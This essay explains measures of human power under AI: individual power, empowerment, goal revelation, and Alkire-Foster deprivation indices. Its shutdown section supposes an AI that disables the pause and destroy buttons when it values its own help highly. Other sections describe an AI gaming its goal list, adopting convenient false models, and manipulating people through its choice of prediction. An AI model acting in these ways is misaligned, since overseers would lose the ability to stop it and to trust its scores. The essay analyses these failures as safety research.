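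The AI would also make promises. Suppose it can do A or B after the person presses one of two unlabelled buttons. The person has to guess, so each goal has a chance of 1/2 and individual power is −1 bit. The AI could raise this to 0 bits by ignoring the buttons and always doing A. But if it labels the buttons and commits to the labels, a person who makes no mistakes has 1 bit. More generally, Heitzig and Potham prove that an AI serving one perfectly rational person can't do better than to commit in advance to the best policy it would have followed anyway. The proof assumes that the person has no goals about the commitment itself.

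The results on shutdown are less reassuring. The AI can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button, each of which gives the person an extra choice. But pausing the AI removes its help temporarily, and destroying it removes that help permanently. In most cases, the AI enables the pause button and disables the destroy button. It leaves both enabled only if it estimates that the person is very unlikely to use the destroy button.

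In one numerical example, the person has 100 units of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI allows pausing only if it expects the person to use the pause button less than about one time in eleven. This calculation treats the units as numbers of attainable goals, but the paper expresses power in bits elsewhere. If the units were bits and ξ and η were both 1, the limit would be about one in a thousand, because losing ten bits divides the number of attainable goals by 1,024.

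In either unit, the more valuable an AI thinks its help is, the more reason it has to disable the pause button. This is a serious safety problem because people may most need to pause an AI when it overestimates how useful it is. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might break down at any time, or turn into an agent that minimises human power. That assumption should discourage the AI from making people depend on it, but they have not shown that it would make the AI accept being switched off.

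The AI could also be paternalistic. In the 2025 version, it can give someone a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. If the person otherwise has 100 attainable goals, the AI provides the pill only if their chance of taking it is below about one in a million at each step. Having the pill slightly increases the person's options, but taking it would end nearly all of them.

The measure doesn't always favor dividing resources equally. An AI dividing money between two people splits it evenly if each additional unit adds the same number of bits. If power rises with the square of the amount, giving everything to one person can score higher. Heitzig and Potham also warn that the AI might gain more power than the people it helps, or give them false beliefs about one another when that would help them attain their goals.

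### The gridworld experiment

The 2025 version includes one learning experiment. A robot and a simulated human share a small grid, and a locked door separates the human from a green square they want to reach. Only the robot can open the door, and it must fetch a key first. The robot doesn't know which square the human wants, and its goal family contains every open cell.

Training had two phases. In the first, the program learned how the human would move when pursuing each possible goal. In the second, the robot learned which of its own actions led to high long-term human power, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and both discount rates at 0.99. Heitzig and Potham ran the training five times from different random starting points, and each time the robot learned to collect the key, unlock the door and then step aside so the human could pass.

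Nobody rewarded the robot for any of these steps, so the experiment shows it can discover a useful plan from the power score alone. But the test was small, with only one human, so the rules about inequality between people had no effect. That human was a program that behaved roughly as the robot's model predicted. Heitzig and Potham also didn't train a comparison robot on empowerment. Such a robot might well have opened the door too, since the empowerment assistant of Du, Tiomkin and colleagues also freed a trapped human on a grid.

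Research on empowerment has moved further towards practical systems. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), for instance, a language model learns to write code that helps people solve more tasks more quickly. Calculating individual power requires knowing the chance of success for every goal in every state, which is feasible on a small grid but not in a large software project. Heitzig and Potham describe a neural-network method for larger problems but are unsure whether its second phase would settle on a stable result. They plan a follow-up paper on estimating the measure at scale.

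### Convenient models and convenient goals

The score depends on the AI's model of the world, and Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce models that are convenient but wrong. They call this "wishful thinking" and consider the model of human behaviour especially vulnerable. In the four-outcome example, the AI could improve the labels to help a person who makes mistakes. But it could also raise the score from 0.36 bits to 1 bit by wrongly concluding that the person never makes mistakes.

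A self-consistent model may still give more than one answer. The 2025 version has an example with one person, one goal and two actions. If the person expects to choose well later, the better action seems more valuable now, so they choose it more often. At one level of rationality, three predictions are self-consistent, with the person taking the better action about 52%, 59% or 72% of the time. The August version avoids this by covering only worlds in which no state can recur.

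A related problem is that a prediction can change the behaviour it is about. If several predictions would come true once announced, an AI could choose the one that suits its objective. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes that the system report a set of probabilities instead. A mathematical rule selects the smallest set that would still be correct after people had read it, so the system has nothing to choose. The set may leave out some single predictions that would also have come true. This method could prevent the AI from manipulating people through its choice of prediction, but it wouldn't correct a model that is wrong about the person.

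The goal family can also distort the score. If the modeller splits A into a Monday and a Tuesday version and the person can choose the day, their power rises from 1 bit to 1.58, as it did with empowerment. If chance decides the day, the person attains each version of A with probability 1/2, and their power falls to 0.58 bits.

Very broad goals distort comparisons too. Adding the goal "one of the four outcomes occurs" gives the person and the AI one more certain success each. The person then has 1.58 bits and the AI 2.32, so the gap falls from 1 bit to 0.74. Coverage has the same effect in this example, because the starting state must also belong to some goal, which both sides have already attained.

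An AI that could influence the goal family could therefore easily improve its results by listing many variants of the goals people already attain and merging the goals they fail to attain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a robot maximising individual power can game the choice of goals, and they have announced a companion paper on this failure and a possible repair. They do not claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself.

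Heitzig and Potham hope to derive goal families from what language models have learned about human goals, which would at least avoid collecting data on each individual. They also suggest using long-term human power as a limit instead of a target. The AI would help its user as usual but avoid actions it expected to reduce that power. This would give it less reason to inflate the score, although it could still use a convenient goal family to make a harmful action look acceptable.

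Their most direct remedy is to make every possible state a goal instead of using a separate list. This also simplifies the calculation, because the program no longer has to go through the goals one by one. But Heitzig and Potham had rejected a similar idea in 2025, partly because the resulting goal family would not behave well when the model of the world became more detailed. The remedy doesn't solve that problem, because an AI that learned to distinguish more states in the areas where people succeed would raise their score without giving them any new opportunities.

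## Counting deprivations across many areas of life

POWER and individual power both combine a person's prospects across many goals, so enough small gains can make up for the loss of something essential. Development economists rule this out with a *deprivation index*, which sets a minimum in each of several areas of life, or domains, and counts the minimums each person fails to reach. Having more than the minimum in one domain doesn't change the count, so it can't make up for a shortfall in another.

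Such an index also needs less information. To calculate empowerment or individual power, a modeller has to know how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. A deprivation index needs only a survey of people's lives that shows whether each answer falls above or below the minimum.

### The Alkire-Foster method

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a widely used way of building these indices. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, apply it to poverty, but it also suits other subjects. Alkire, Foster and colleagues, in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, set out the steps, which are roughly as follows:

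1. Choose the domains, and find data on all of them for the same people.
2. Set a cut-off in each domain. Anyone below it is deprived in that domain.
3. Give each domain a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. For each person, add up the weights of the domains in which they are deprived. The total is their deprivation score.
5. Set a second cut-off, this time for the score. People who reach it count as multiply deprived or, in studies of poverty, as poor.
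6. Find the share of the population that is multiply deprived, *H*, and the average deprivation score of those people, *A*.

The index, which Alkire and Foster call the adjusted headcount ratio, is

*M*₀ = *H* × *A*.

The second cut-off is the main innovation. Earlier studies mostly counted people as poor if they were deprived in at least one domain, or only if they were deprived in all of them. *Understandings and Misunderstandings of Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2011) cites a study of India in which 97% of the population was deprived in at least one of ten domains and 0.1% was deprived in all ten. A cut-off between these extremes is more useful for finding the people who are worst off.

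*H* stays the same when someone who is already multiply deprived becomes deprived in another domain. Multiplying by *A* corrects this, so *M*₀ rises. *M*₀ equals the deprivations of the multiply deprived as a share of all the deprivations there would be if everyone were deprived in every domain.

*M*₀ ignores how far below a cut-off someone is. If the data are numbers such as incomes, multiplying *M*₀ by the average shortfall, as a fraction of the cut-off, accounts for this. Squaring each shortfall before averaging gives more weight to severe ones. Neither version makes sense for answers like "fair" or "poor" health, because nobody can say how far apart those answers are.

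### A worked example

In a hypothetical town, AI systems help decide who gets loans, job interviews and benefit payments. A survey of five residents covers five equally weighted domains: income, redress (getting a human to reconsider a decision), information (finding out the reasons for a decision), political voice, and fallback (being able to manage without the AI systems). A cross marks a deprivation.

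| Person | Income | Redress | Information | Political voice | Fallback | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | | | | | | 0 |
| Ben | | | × | | | 1 |
| Chloe | | × | × | | | 2 |
| Dan | | × | × | | × | 3 |
| Eva | × | × | | × | × | 4 |

Suppose the second cut-off is two deprivations. Chloe, Dan and Eva reach it, so *H* is 3/5, or 0.6. They are deprived in 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5 of the domains, so the average share, *A*, is also 0.6. The index is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Counting crosses gives the same answer, since these three people have 9 of the 25 possible deprivations.

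The result can be broken down by group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have permanent jobs, while Dan and Eva find work through an app. The index is 2/15, or about 0.13, for permanent employees and 7/10 for app workers. Weighting them by group size gives 0.36 again. The app workers are 40% of the population but have 78% of the deprivations that count.

The index can also be broken down by domain. Three of the five people (60%) are both multiply deprived and without redress. The corresponding figures are 40% for information, 40% for fallback, and 20% each for income and political voice. The five figures average 36%. Redress accounts for a third of the total, so a town that wanted to lower the index might start with its appeals process.

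Ben's cross doesn't count, because he has only one. The index is meant to describe people with several deprivations at once, which makes it less suited to measuring loss of power. If Ana lost every means of appealing against a decision, the index would stay at 0.36. With a second cut-off of one, it would start at 0.40 and rise to 0.44. Alkire and Foster consider a cut-off of one appropriate when every deprivation is a grave abuse of human rights. It also seems better for an early warning about AI, provided the domains are few and the minimums low enough that most people don't already count as deprived.

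Even then, the index would miss any loss that leaves a person above the minimum. Ana's income could halve without changing the result if she still had enough to live on.

### Deprivations that fall on the same people

Separate averages for each domain can't show whether the same people are deprived in several of them. Alkire and Foster compare two groups of four people and four domains. In the first group, one person is deprived in every domain and the others in none. In the second, each person is deprived in one domain, a different one for each. In both groups, a quarter of the people are deprived in each domain, so the averages are identical. With a second cut-off of two, *M*₀ is 1/4 for the first group and 0 for the second.

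This difference matters for power because people can often use one option to make up for the loss of another. If an AI system rejects someone's loan application, they may be able to appeal, borrow elsewhere or campaign for different rules. A person who can do none of these may be stuck with the decision. *M*₀ reflects this only in part, because once a person is past the second cut-off, each further deprivation adds the same amount, even if the fourth does far more damage than the third.

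Alkire and Foster tried the method on a 2004 survey of 45,884 American adults. The domains were income, health, health insurance and schooling, and the second cut-off was two domains. Hispanic adults made up 37.5% of the people below the income poverty line but 46.6% of the multiply deprived. African-American adults made up 20% of the first group and 16% of the second. Much of the difference arises because a measure of income leaves out missing health insurance and unfinished schooling, which together accounted for about two-thirds of the score for Hispanic adults. Among the three largest groups, Hispanic adults had the highest score and white adults the lowest for every second cut-off from one to four.

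Two places can also have the same score for different reasons. The Indian state of Madhya Pradesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo both scored 0.39 on the Multidimensional Poverty Index, which applies the method to 104 developing countries. Poor nutrition accounted for 21.6% of the score in Madhya Pradesh but only 7.2% in the Congo, where children missing school contributed the most.

### An index that measures a gap

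A deprivation index normally describes one population, but *The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index*, by Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues, also compares two people in the same household. The index tracks Feed the Future, an American aid programme that initially covered 19 countries. According to Chai and Lam (2025), it is still widely used in research and policy. "Empowerment" in the index's name has its everyday meaning of control over one's own life and is unrelated to channel capacity.

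Interviewers ask the main woman and the main man in each household the same questions. The table summarises the requirements in the International Food Policy Research Institute's *WEAI Instructional Guide* (2024). Each of the five domains has a total weight of 1/5.

| Domain | Indicator | Weight | A person passes if they |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Input in decisions | 1/10 | have some say in at least two kinds of farming decision, or feel they could |
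| | Autonomy | 1/10 | act mainly on their own values in at least one area of farming |
| Resources | Ownership | 1/15 | own a major asset, alone or jointly |
| | Buying and selling | 1/15 | help decide whether to buy, sell, rent out or give away farm assets |
| | Credit | 1/15 | take part in at least one decision about the household's borrowing |
| Income | Control over income | 1/5 | have some say in how the household uses income |
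| Leadership | Group membership | 1/10 | belong to at least one community group |
| | Public speaking | 1/10 | feel comfortable speaking up in public |
| Time | Workload | 1/10 | worked no more than 10.5 hours in the past day |
| | Leisure | 1/10 | are satisfied with their free time |

A person's score is the total weight of the indicators they pass, and the standard for counting as empowered is 0.8. If *p* is the share of women who reach the standard and *a* is the average score of the rest, the first part of the index is

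*D* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *a*.

This is 1 minus the adjusted headcount ratio, so higher is better. The second part, the Gender Parity Index, covers households with both a woman and a man. A household has parity if the woman reaches the standard or scores at least as high as the man. If *h* is the share of households without parity and *g* is the average gap in those households, then

*G* = 1 − *h* × *g*.

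The gap is the difference between the two scores divided by the man's score. Any score above 0.8 is treated as 0.8. A woman with 0.2 and a man with 0.5 have a gap of 60%. The complete index is 0.9 × *D* + 0.1 × *G*.

Suppose 40% of the women in a village reach the standard and the rest average 0.55. Then *D* is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.73. If 40% of households lack parity and their average gap is 25%, *G* is 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.90. The index is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.90, or about 0.75.

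The parity part can improve without any woman gaining control, as any measure of a gap might. It treats a household as equal if the woman and man both score 0.2, or if she scores 0.5 and he scores 0.2. If the men in the unequal households lost enough control to match the women, *G* would rise to 1 and the complete index would rise by 0.01. The small weight on *G* limits this effect, and publishing *D* separately would show that the women's scores had not changed. The comparison also depends on both people answering the same questions about similar lives, which is difficult to arrange for a person and an AI.

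The autonomy indicator is meant to distinguish people who comply out of fear from people who are content, a problem that Rommeswinkel's measure of freedom left open. The survey asks farmers to rate, from 1 to 4, how true it is that they act as they do to avoid trouble with someone, to avoid others' disapproval, or because they think it is right. The score is three times the rating for thinking it is right, minus twice the rating for avoiding trouble, minus the rating for avoiding disapproval. It runs from −9, for someone who acts only under pressure, to 9, for someone who acts only on their own values. People pass if they score above 1 in at least one area of farming. Two women who plant the same crop every year could therefore get very different scores, depending on their reasons.

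### Choosing domains for people affected by AI

The American aid agency USAID chose the five domains of the agricultural index to match the priorities of its own programmes, although researchers also found support for them in earlier studies. A company designing an index of AI's effects could similarly choose domains in which its product performs well, such as speed of service, and leave out the ability to appeal.

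*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) argues that the people affected should help choose what is measured. Its example is software that suggests the next word in a text message. Researchers had tried to make the software fairer by improving its accuracy for African-American English, though this made it somewhat less accurate for standard American English. They treated accuracy as a resource that everyone would want more of. Speakers of African-American English might be glad to have fewer of their words flagged as misspelled, or they might find the suggestions stereotyping. The researchers couldn't tell, because they had tested the software on anonymous online workers who only pretended to speak one variety or the other.

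Lundgard adapts a five-step process from earlier work on capabilities. People affected by a system choose the capabilities that matter, then choose indicators for each. Designers can convert the indicators to a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them, for example by averaging. They revise the system until everyone reaches a baseline, then raise the baseline. For an online hiring platform, the capabilities might include completing the application test with a screen reader and being able to contact a human recruiter.

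Each of the five domains in the worked example has a reasonable argument behind it. Lundgard connects information and redress to Nussbaum's list of central capabilities. Someone who never learns why a lender rejected them can't plan a better application, and someone who can't contest the decision has less control over their surroundings. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose income and political voice if economies and governments stop needing them. The fallback domain covers dependence, which matters because people who can't do without a system are in a weak position to object to how its owner runs it.

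The minimums are harder to choose. The following are only illustrations.

| Domain | A possible minimum |
|---|---|
| Income | The household can pay for food, housing and heating |
| Redress | The person could get someone with authority to reconsider an automated decision within a month |
| Information | The person could find out the main reasons for such a decision |
| Political voice | The person could take part in a vote, hearing or union negotiation about how AI is used |
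| Fallback | The person could go a month without the system and keep their job, medical care and social contacts |

An index like this would be better at detecting absolute disempowerment than relative disempowerment. It doesn't measure what AI systems can do, so their power could grow a thousandfold without changing the index. In the four-outcome example, if the minimum were a choice between two outcomes, the person would not count as deprived whether the AI had four buttons or four thousand. The index would detect relative losses only if they pushed people below a minimum, most likely the one for political voice.

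The affected people may disagree about what belongs on the list, and those who have never had a right of appeal may not think to ask for one. Lundgard also reports the criticism that powerful institutions can turn participation into an empty formality. A fixed list like Nussbaum's would protect people who have learned to expect little. Alkire and Foster, like Sen, would prefer repeated public deliberation, but accept that a technical committee may have to decide, perhaps using a constitution or earlier consultations. For AI, a workable compromise might be to set a few domains that no company or agency can remove and let the affected people add others.

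### One number or several

The economist Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, objected to combining the domains at all. Ravallion (2010), in *Guest Blog*, says that the Multidimensional Poverty Index adds apples and oranges without knowing their prices. Its weights imply that a child's death is as bad as having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and owning almost no household goods. He accepts that governments sometimes have to make such judgments, but thinks they should make them openly and for a particular policy, because the right trade-off varies from country to country.

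The worked example has the same problem. Suppose Eva regains the right to appeal and Dan loses his income. Nine deprivations still count, so the index stays at 0.36. If income had twice the weight of each other domain and the second cut-off were a third of the total weight, the index would rise from 0.33 to 0.37. Whether the town has got worse therefore depends on the weight chosen for income.

Alkire and Foster reply that the weights are value judgments and should be public, so that critics can propose others and check whether the conclusions change. They doubt that prices would be a better guide, since many important things have no market. They also point out that economists tolerate strange trade-offs in the ordinary poverty rate, which falls if one poor person rises just above the poverty line while another loses almost everything. This last reply is weak, because the poverty rate's faults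 don't excuse faults in their own measure.

Ravallion's practical objection is that all the data must come from one survey. The Multidimensional Poverty Index omits better data on almost every component because those data came from other surveys. An AI index would face the same constraint. Employment records, complaints to regulators and election surveys might each be excellent, but unless someone could link them, they wouldn't show whether the people without redress also lacked income.

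Alkire and Foster's strongest reply is that separate indicators can't show this either. In a later paper, *On Multidimensional Indices of Poverty*, Ravallion (2012) argues for a credible set of indices instead of a single one. The two sides are closer than they seem, because researchers can always report an index built from one survey alongside its components. Alkire and Robles (2016) take roughly this approach in *Measuring Multidimensional Poverty*, with data on ten indicators from 101 developing countries. They start with the separate indicators, then look at how many deprivations people have at once, and compare both with the combined index. For AI, the separate figures should probably come first, with the combined index as a guide to where problems overlap.

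The case for caution is stronger if the index becomes a target. If redress were restored to Chloe, her one remaining deprivation would no longer count, so the index would fall from 0.36 to 0.28. Restoring it to Eva would lower the index only to 0.32. A company judged by the index would therefore have a reason to help the people nearest the cut-off first, even though Eva is worse off. A second cut-off of one would remove this incentive, because every deprivation would count equally.

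### What people do and what they could do

Most surveys record functionings, not capabilities, so they can't distinguish fasting from starving. Alkire and Foster say a deprivation in a valued functioning is only "suggestive" of a missing capability. Assuming that the capability is missing, they present *M*₀ as a measure of "unfreedom", closely related to Pattanaik and Xu's method of counting options. The assumption is reasonable for very low minimums, because few people choose to be malnourished. It is less reasonable for redress, since a person who has never appealed against a decision may have had no reason to.

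The opposite error, missing a real deprivation, is also possible. Foster imagines that his graduate, Jill, becomes a teacher because her society has closed engineering and most other careers to women. A survey of jobs and incomes would not detect this, nor would it detect whether someone had manipulated her preferences or made the choice for her.

The agricultural index partly solves this by asking people directly about their options. To measure input in farming decisions, interviewers ask how far people feel they could make their own decisions if they wanted to. A woman who leaves the choice of crops to her husband still passes if she feels she could take part in at least two such decisions. The minimums for redress, information, political voice and fallback in the table above use "could" for the same reason.

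Other indicators meant to measure options can easily end up measuring achievements. Alkire and colleagues say that people can pass the credit test if their household has access to credit, even if it hasn't borrowed. But IFPRI defines access as having taken out a loan in the past 12 months, so someone who could easily borrow but doesn't need to will fail. Group membership has a similar problem. A 23-year-old woman in Bangladesh told researchers that she wasn't interested in joining any group because, as a woman, she only did the household's work. The index records that she isn't a member, but not whether she chose freely or accepted a restriction.

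Asking people what they could do works only if they know the answer. Someone may wrongly believe, until they try, that they could get a human to review an automated decision. Researchers could check answers about redress and information by filing real appeals and requests and recording what happens. Fallback, the ability to manage without a system, is harder to test because the only direct way is to take the system away.

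## Whether a measure of power needs goals

A deprivation index depends on a list of the areas of life that matter, and individual power depends on a list of goals. Empowerment needs neither list, which its defenders consider its main advantage. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that people may act against their stated goals, not know what their goals are, or change them, and that an assistant that is slightly wrong about what someone wants can do direct harm. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* adds that a system trained to satisfy people's preferences may learn to manipulate them.

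Defenders of goal-based measures reply that influence over things nobody cares about is not power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. Someone who could rearrange the dust in a million ways but could not clean the room would have high empowerment but very little power.

Unknown and changing goals are a problem for an assistant that tries to guess what a person wants. Individual power doesn't require this guess, because it covers every goal on the list whether or not the person has it. But someone still has to write the list, and it may be wrong. The remaining dispute is whether a possibly faulty list is better than counting every difference an agent can make.

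### Goal revelation

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment and individual power through a third quantity, *goal revelation*. Imagine an observer who knows the list of goals and how a person would pursue each one, but not which one the person is pursuing today. The observer watches what happens and tries to work it out. Goal revelation is the number of bits they learn on average:

*R* = *H*(*G*) − *H*(*G* | *ξ*).

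*G* is the person's goal, and *ξ* is the full sequence of states. *H*(*G*) is the observer's uncertainty about the goal before seeing *ξ*, and *H*(*G* | *ξ*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With *N* equally likely goals, revelation can't exceed log₂ *N*, however rich the environment is.

It can fall short of this for two reasons. First, several goals may lead to the same behaviour. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, watching the person reveals at most one bit about their goal. Second, different behaviours may lead to the same events, as when a button is disconnected and pressing it changes nothing.

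### The chain from attainment to empowerment

The main theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information generated by behaviour ≤ empowerment.

To derive the floor, suppose that no course of events can satisfy two goals. The observer can then simply guess that whichever goal came true was the one the person was pursuing. This guess is right at least as often as people attain their goals. An observer who usually guesses right can't be missing much information, and a standard result called Fano's inequality makes this precise. If the guess is wrong with probability *e*, the observer is still missing at most

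*h*(*e*) + *e* · log₂(*N* − 1)

bits. Here *h*(*e*) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the other term covers which of the remaining goals it might have been. Individual power, *I*, limits the error rate to at most 1 − 2^*I*/*N*. Using this limit for *e* and subtracting the missing bits from log₂ *N* gives the floor. It is zero if the limit is no better than random guessing, and it reaches log₂ *N* when the person is certain to attain any goal on the list.

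The middle inequality holds because a person's goal affects the world only through what the person does. Events therefore can't carry more information about the goal than the person's actions put into them. People also react to events, so their actions carry information about what has already happened. To account for this in the proof, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count only the influence of actions on later states, using a result from the information theorist James Massey.

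The last inequality holds because empowerment is the maximum over every possible way of acting, including the way people actually act. The version of empowerment used here lets the person respond to events and counts the whole course of events, not only the end state.

The theorem assumes that the person keeps one goal throughout an episode of fixed length and that everyone can see the full state. The floor also requires that the observer consider all goals equally likely, and that the goals be mutually exclusive and unattained at the start. Real goals often overlap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make them exclusive by counting only the first one reached, so someone who walks through the kitchen to the garden counts as having failed to reach the garden if the kitchen is also a listed goal. They also derive a floor that allows overlapping goals and that analysts could compute from usage logs.

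The example of the person with four outcomes shows where gaps can occur in the chain. In the table, A and B are the only goals, ζ (the preference for reliability in individual power) is 1, and all figures are in bits.

| Quantity | Nothing goes wrong | Buttons fail one time in five | Person errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Goal revelation | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
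| Information generated by behaviour | 1 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Empowerment | 1 | 0.28 | 1 |

An accidental press changes the world as much as a deliberate one, so a person who makes such errors still generates a full bit of information, but only 0.28 bits of it concern what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the other 0.72 bits "goal-blind influence". The floor is also weaker than it appears in the table, because it drops to 0.06 bits in the last two columns with the usual ζ of 2.

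### A board of useless switches

High empowerment does not guarantee that a person can reach their goal. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' counterexample, a person in a hall with four adjoining rooms wants to enter one particular room and has three steps in which to act. The hall also has a board of seven switches. A robot can either make the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and disable the switches.

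With the switches working, the person can flip any one of the seven or wait at each of the three steps. That gives 8³ = 512 courses of events, or 9 bits. With the rooms open, the person can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps and stay there, or never enter one. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits.

| | Switches work | Rooms open |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
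| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of attaining the goal | 0% | 100% |

A robot maximising the person's empowerment would block every room. With four goals, five switches are enough to make it do this for any number of steps, and adding switches or steps can make its preference for blocking the rooms arbitrarily strong.

If the person used the switches to signal which room they want, goal revelation would rise to at most 2 bits, but the rooms would stay blocked because nobody in the example responds to signals. If someone did respond, the goals would become attainable and individual power would rise too.

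Empowerment does exclude some useless options. In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot operates several doors, and the person's empowerment doesn't increase when it opens one that is too small for them or a second door to the same place. The switches count because each one changes something the sensors register. In tests by Song and colleagues, invalid commands raised the scores of small language models for the same reason. Song and colleagues also note that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

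### Swapped commands

Goal revelation doesn't guarantee attainment either. Suppose a person has two possible goals and an interface with a command for each. Each command works 90% of the time and otherwise ends the episode in a failure that looks the same whichever command the person gave. An observer gains one bit from a success, which reveals the person's goal, and nothing from a failure, so revelation is 0.9 bits.

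If the commands are swapped, asking for A produces B and asking for B produces A. An observer who knows this can still identify the goal 90% of the time, by reading an A as a sign that the person wanted B. Revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the person's chance of getting what they want falls from 90% to zero, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

Empowerment also misses the swap, because relabelling the outcomes doesn't change how much the commands affect them. Only a measure of whether people get what they were trying to get will detect the swap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore conclude that guarantees about a person's power can come only from the attainment end of the chain.

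How much this matters depends on whether people learn. In the example, the person keeps giving the same commands. In real life they would probably notice, start giving the opposite command, and succeed 90% of the time again. Empowerment would then have correctly measured what they could achieve, even before they adapted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan with an earlier version of the problem, in which randomly rearranging a user's key bindings doesn't change how much information the commands carry about the results. Their solution relied on users adapting. They assumed that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface, and added a term to the objective that penalises the noise.

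Measuring individual power doesn't require that assumption, though it does require an accurate model of what the person knows. If an AI system's model wrongly represented people as having understood the swap, the system would give the interface a high score.

### How often the measures disagree

Both counterexamples are contrived, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated states (1,000 environments of 50 states each). In each state, a simulated person acts once, choosing among eight actions, each of which leads to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Every outcome is also a goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to attain the goal they are pursuing.

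The chain held in every state, as it must. Mean empowerment was 0.585 bits, mean goal revelation 0.497 and the mean floor 0.274. With five goals, revelation could have been as high as 2.32 bits. Most of the shortfall, 1.69 bits, arose because different actions often led to the same outcome by chance. Another 0.14 bits arose because two or more goals called for the same action in about a third of the states.

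The researchers then compared how the measures ranked the 50 states of an environment. The rank correlation was 0.75 between empowerment and revelation, 0.62 between revelation and the floor, and 0.58 between empowerment and the floor. In this simulation the floor ranks states exactly as individual power does, so 0.58 is also the rank correlation between empowerment and individual power. At that correlation, two measures put a pair of states in the same order about 79% of the time.

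Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two unrelated scores would pick the same state out of 50 only 2% of the time, so the agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip suggests. Many of the disagreements were also small. On average, the state with the highest floor had more revelation than about 96% of the states in its environment.

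However, the set-up favours agreement. Because every outcome is a goal, there is nothing like the board of useless switches. No commands are swapped either, and the person knows which action is best for each goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that introducing useless options or swapped commands could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The correlation between empowerment and revelation also fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Any real workplace or city has far more of both. So even where people might want any possible outcome, empowerment is only a rough substitute for individual power.

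### When the list of goals is wrong

All these comparisons assume a fixed list of goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that a different list would give different numbers. The switches are useless only because no goal on the list involves them. Suppose they control seven lamps, and the modeller adds turning on each lamp as a separate goal. Individual power is then log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, with the switches working and 2 bits with the rooms open, so changing only the list of goals has reversed the ranking.

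Leaving a goal off the list can be worse. In the four-outcome example, suppose the list contains A, C and D but not B. The person's individual power is 0 bits both while the two buttons work and after they lose the button for B, so the measure does not reflect the loss of their last real choice. Empowerment does, falling from 1 bit to 0. The best argument for empowerment as a safeguard is that nobody has to foresee what people will want.

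But the protection is weak, because every outcome counts equally. Suppose all the rooms are open, all seven switches work, and the person has one step. They can bring about twelve outcomes, including doing nothing, so their empowerment is 3.58 bits. Blocking all four rooms lowers it to 3 bits, but disconnecting five switches instead lowers it to 2.81. By this measure, losing five useless switches is worse than losing every goal. In a larger world, someone with 2,000 reachable outcomes who loses a vital one loses only about 0.0007 bits.

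Empowerment also makes some assumptions about goals. Heitzig and Potham compare it with individual power for a single choice, where every outcome is a goal, the person chooses perfectly and ζ is 1. They prove that individual power is then at least as high as empowerment, and that the two are equal if each action has only one possible result. In that case, empowerment is individual power with a list of goals that contains every outcome the sensors can tell apart, so whoever chooses the sensors in effect chooses the goals.

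Du and colleagues also tested what happens when the list of goals is wrong, by running their simulation of a trapped person with two candidate goals, neither of which was the real one. The assistant that inferred goals succeeded in only 55% of trials when the person started in the centre of the grid and 92% when they started in a corner, whereas the empowerment assistant always succeeded. If the goal-inferring assistant put a block on the real goal, the person waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue, and neither made progress. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment at that moment would have solved the problem.

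This is good evidence against relying on a guess about someone's goal, but weaker evidence against individual power, which counts every goal on the list at once. A robot maximising individual power would have a reason to keep all the listed squares clear. It could still make a similar mistake with a square missing from its list, since covering that square would often not reduce individual power.

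In the bystander experiments by Yang and colleagues, assistants that maximised empowerment did harm less often than assistants that inferred goals. But among the worst cases for assistants that could only push boxes, the only ones the researchers saw stand on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode were maximising empowerment. An assistant helping the user towards a particular square was less likely to end up on the bystander's goal by accident.

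The most practical evidence for leaving goals out comes from the programming assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which learns to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. It finds these points by using a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation is. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The assistant never tried to infer what anyone wanted. But it learned from programs that people had chosen to write, so human goals had already shaped which continuations it rated as predictable. An assistant that counted every possible program equally might do much worse.

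A list of possible goals doesn't solve every problem with empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child and then have far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant maximising their empowerment might try to prevent them from having the child. An assistant maximising individual power might do the same if the list contained a hundred goals about holidays and only one about having a family.

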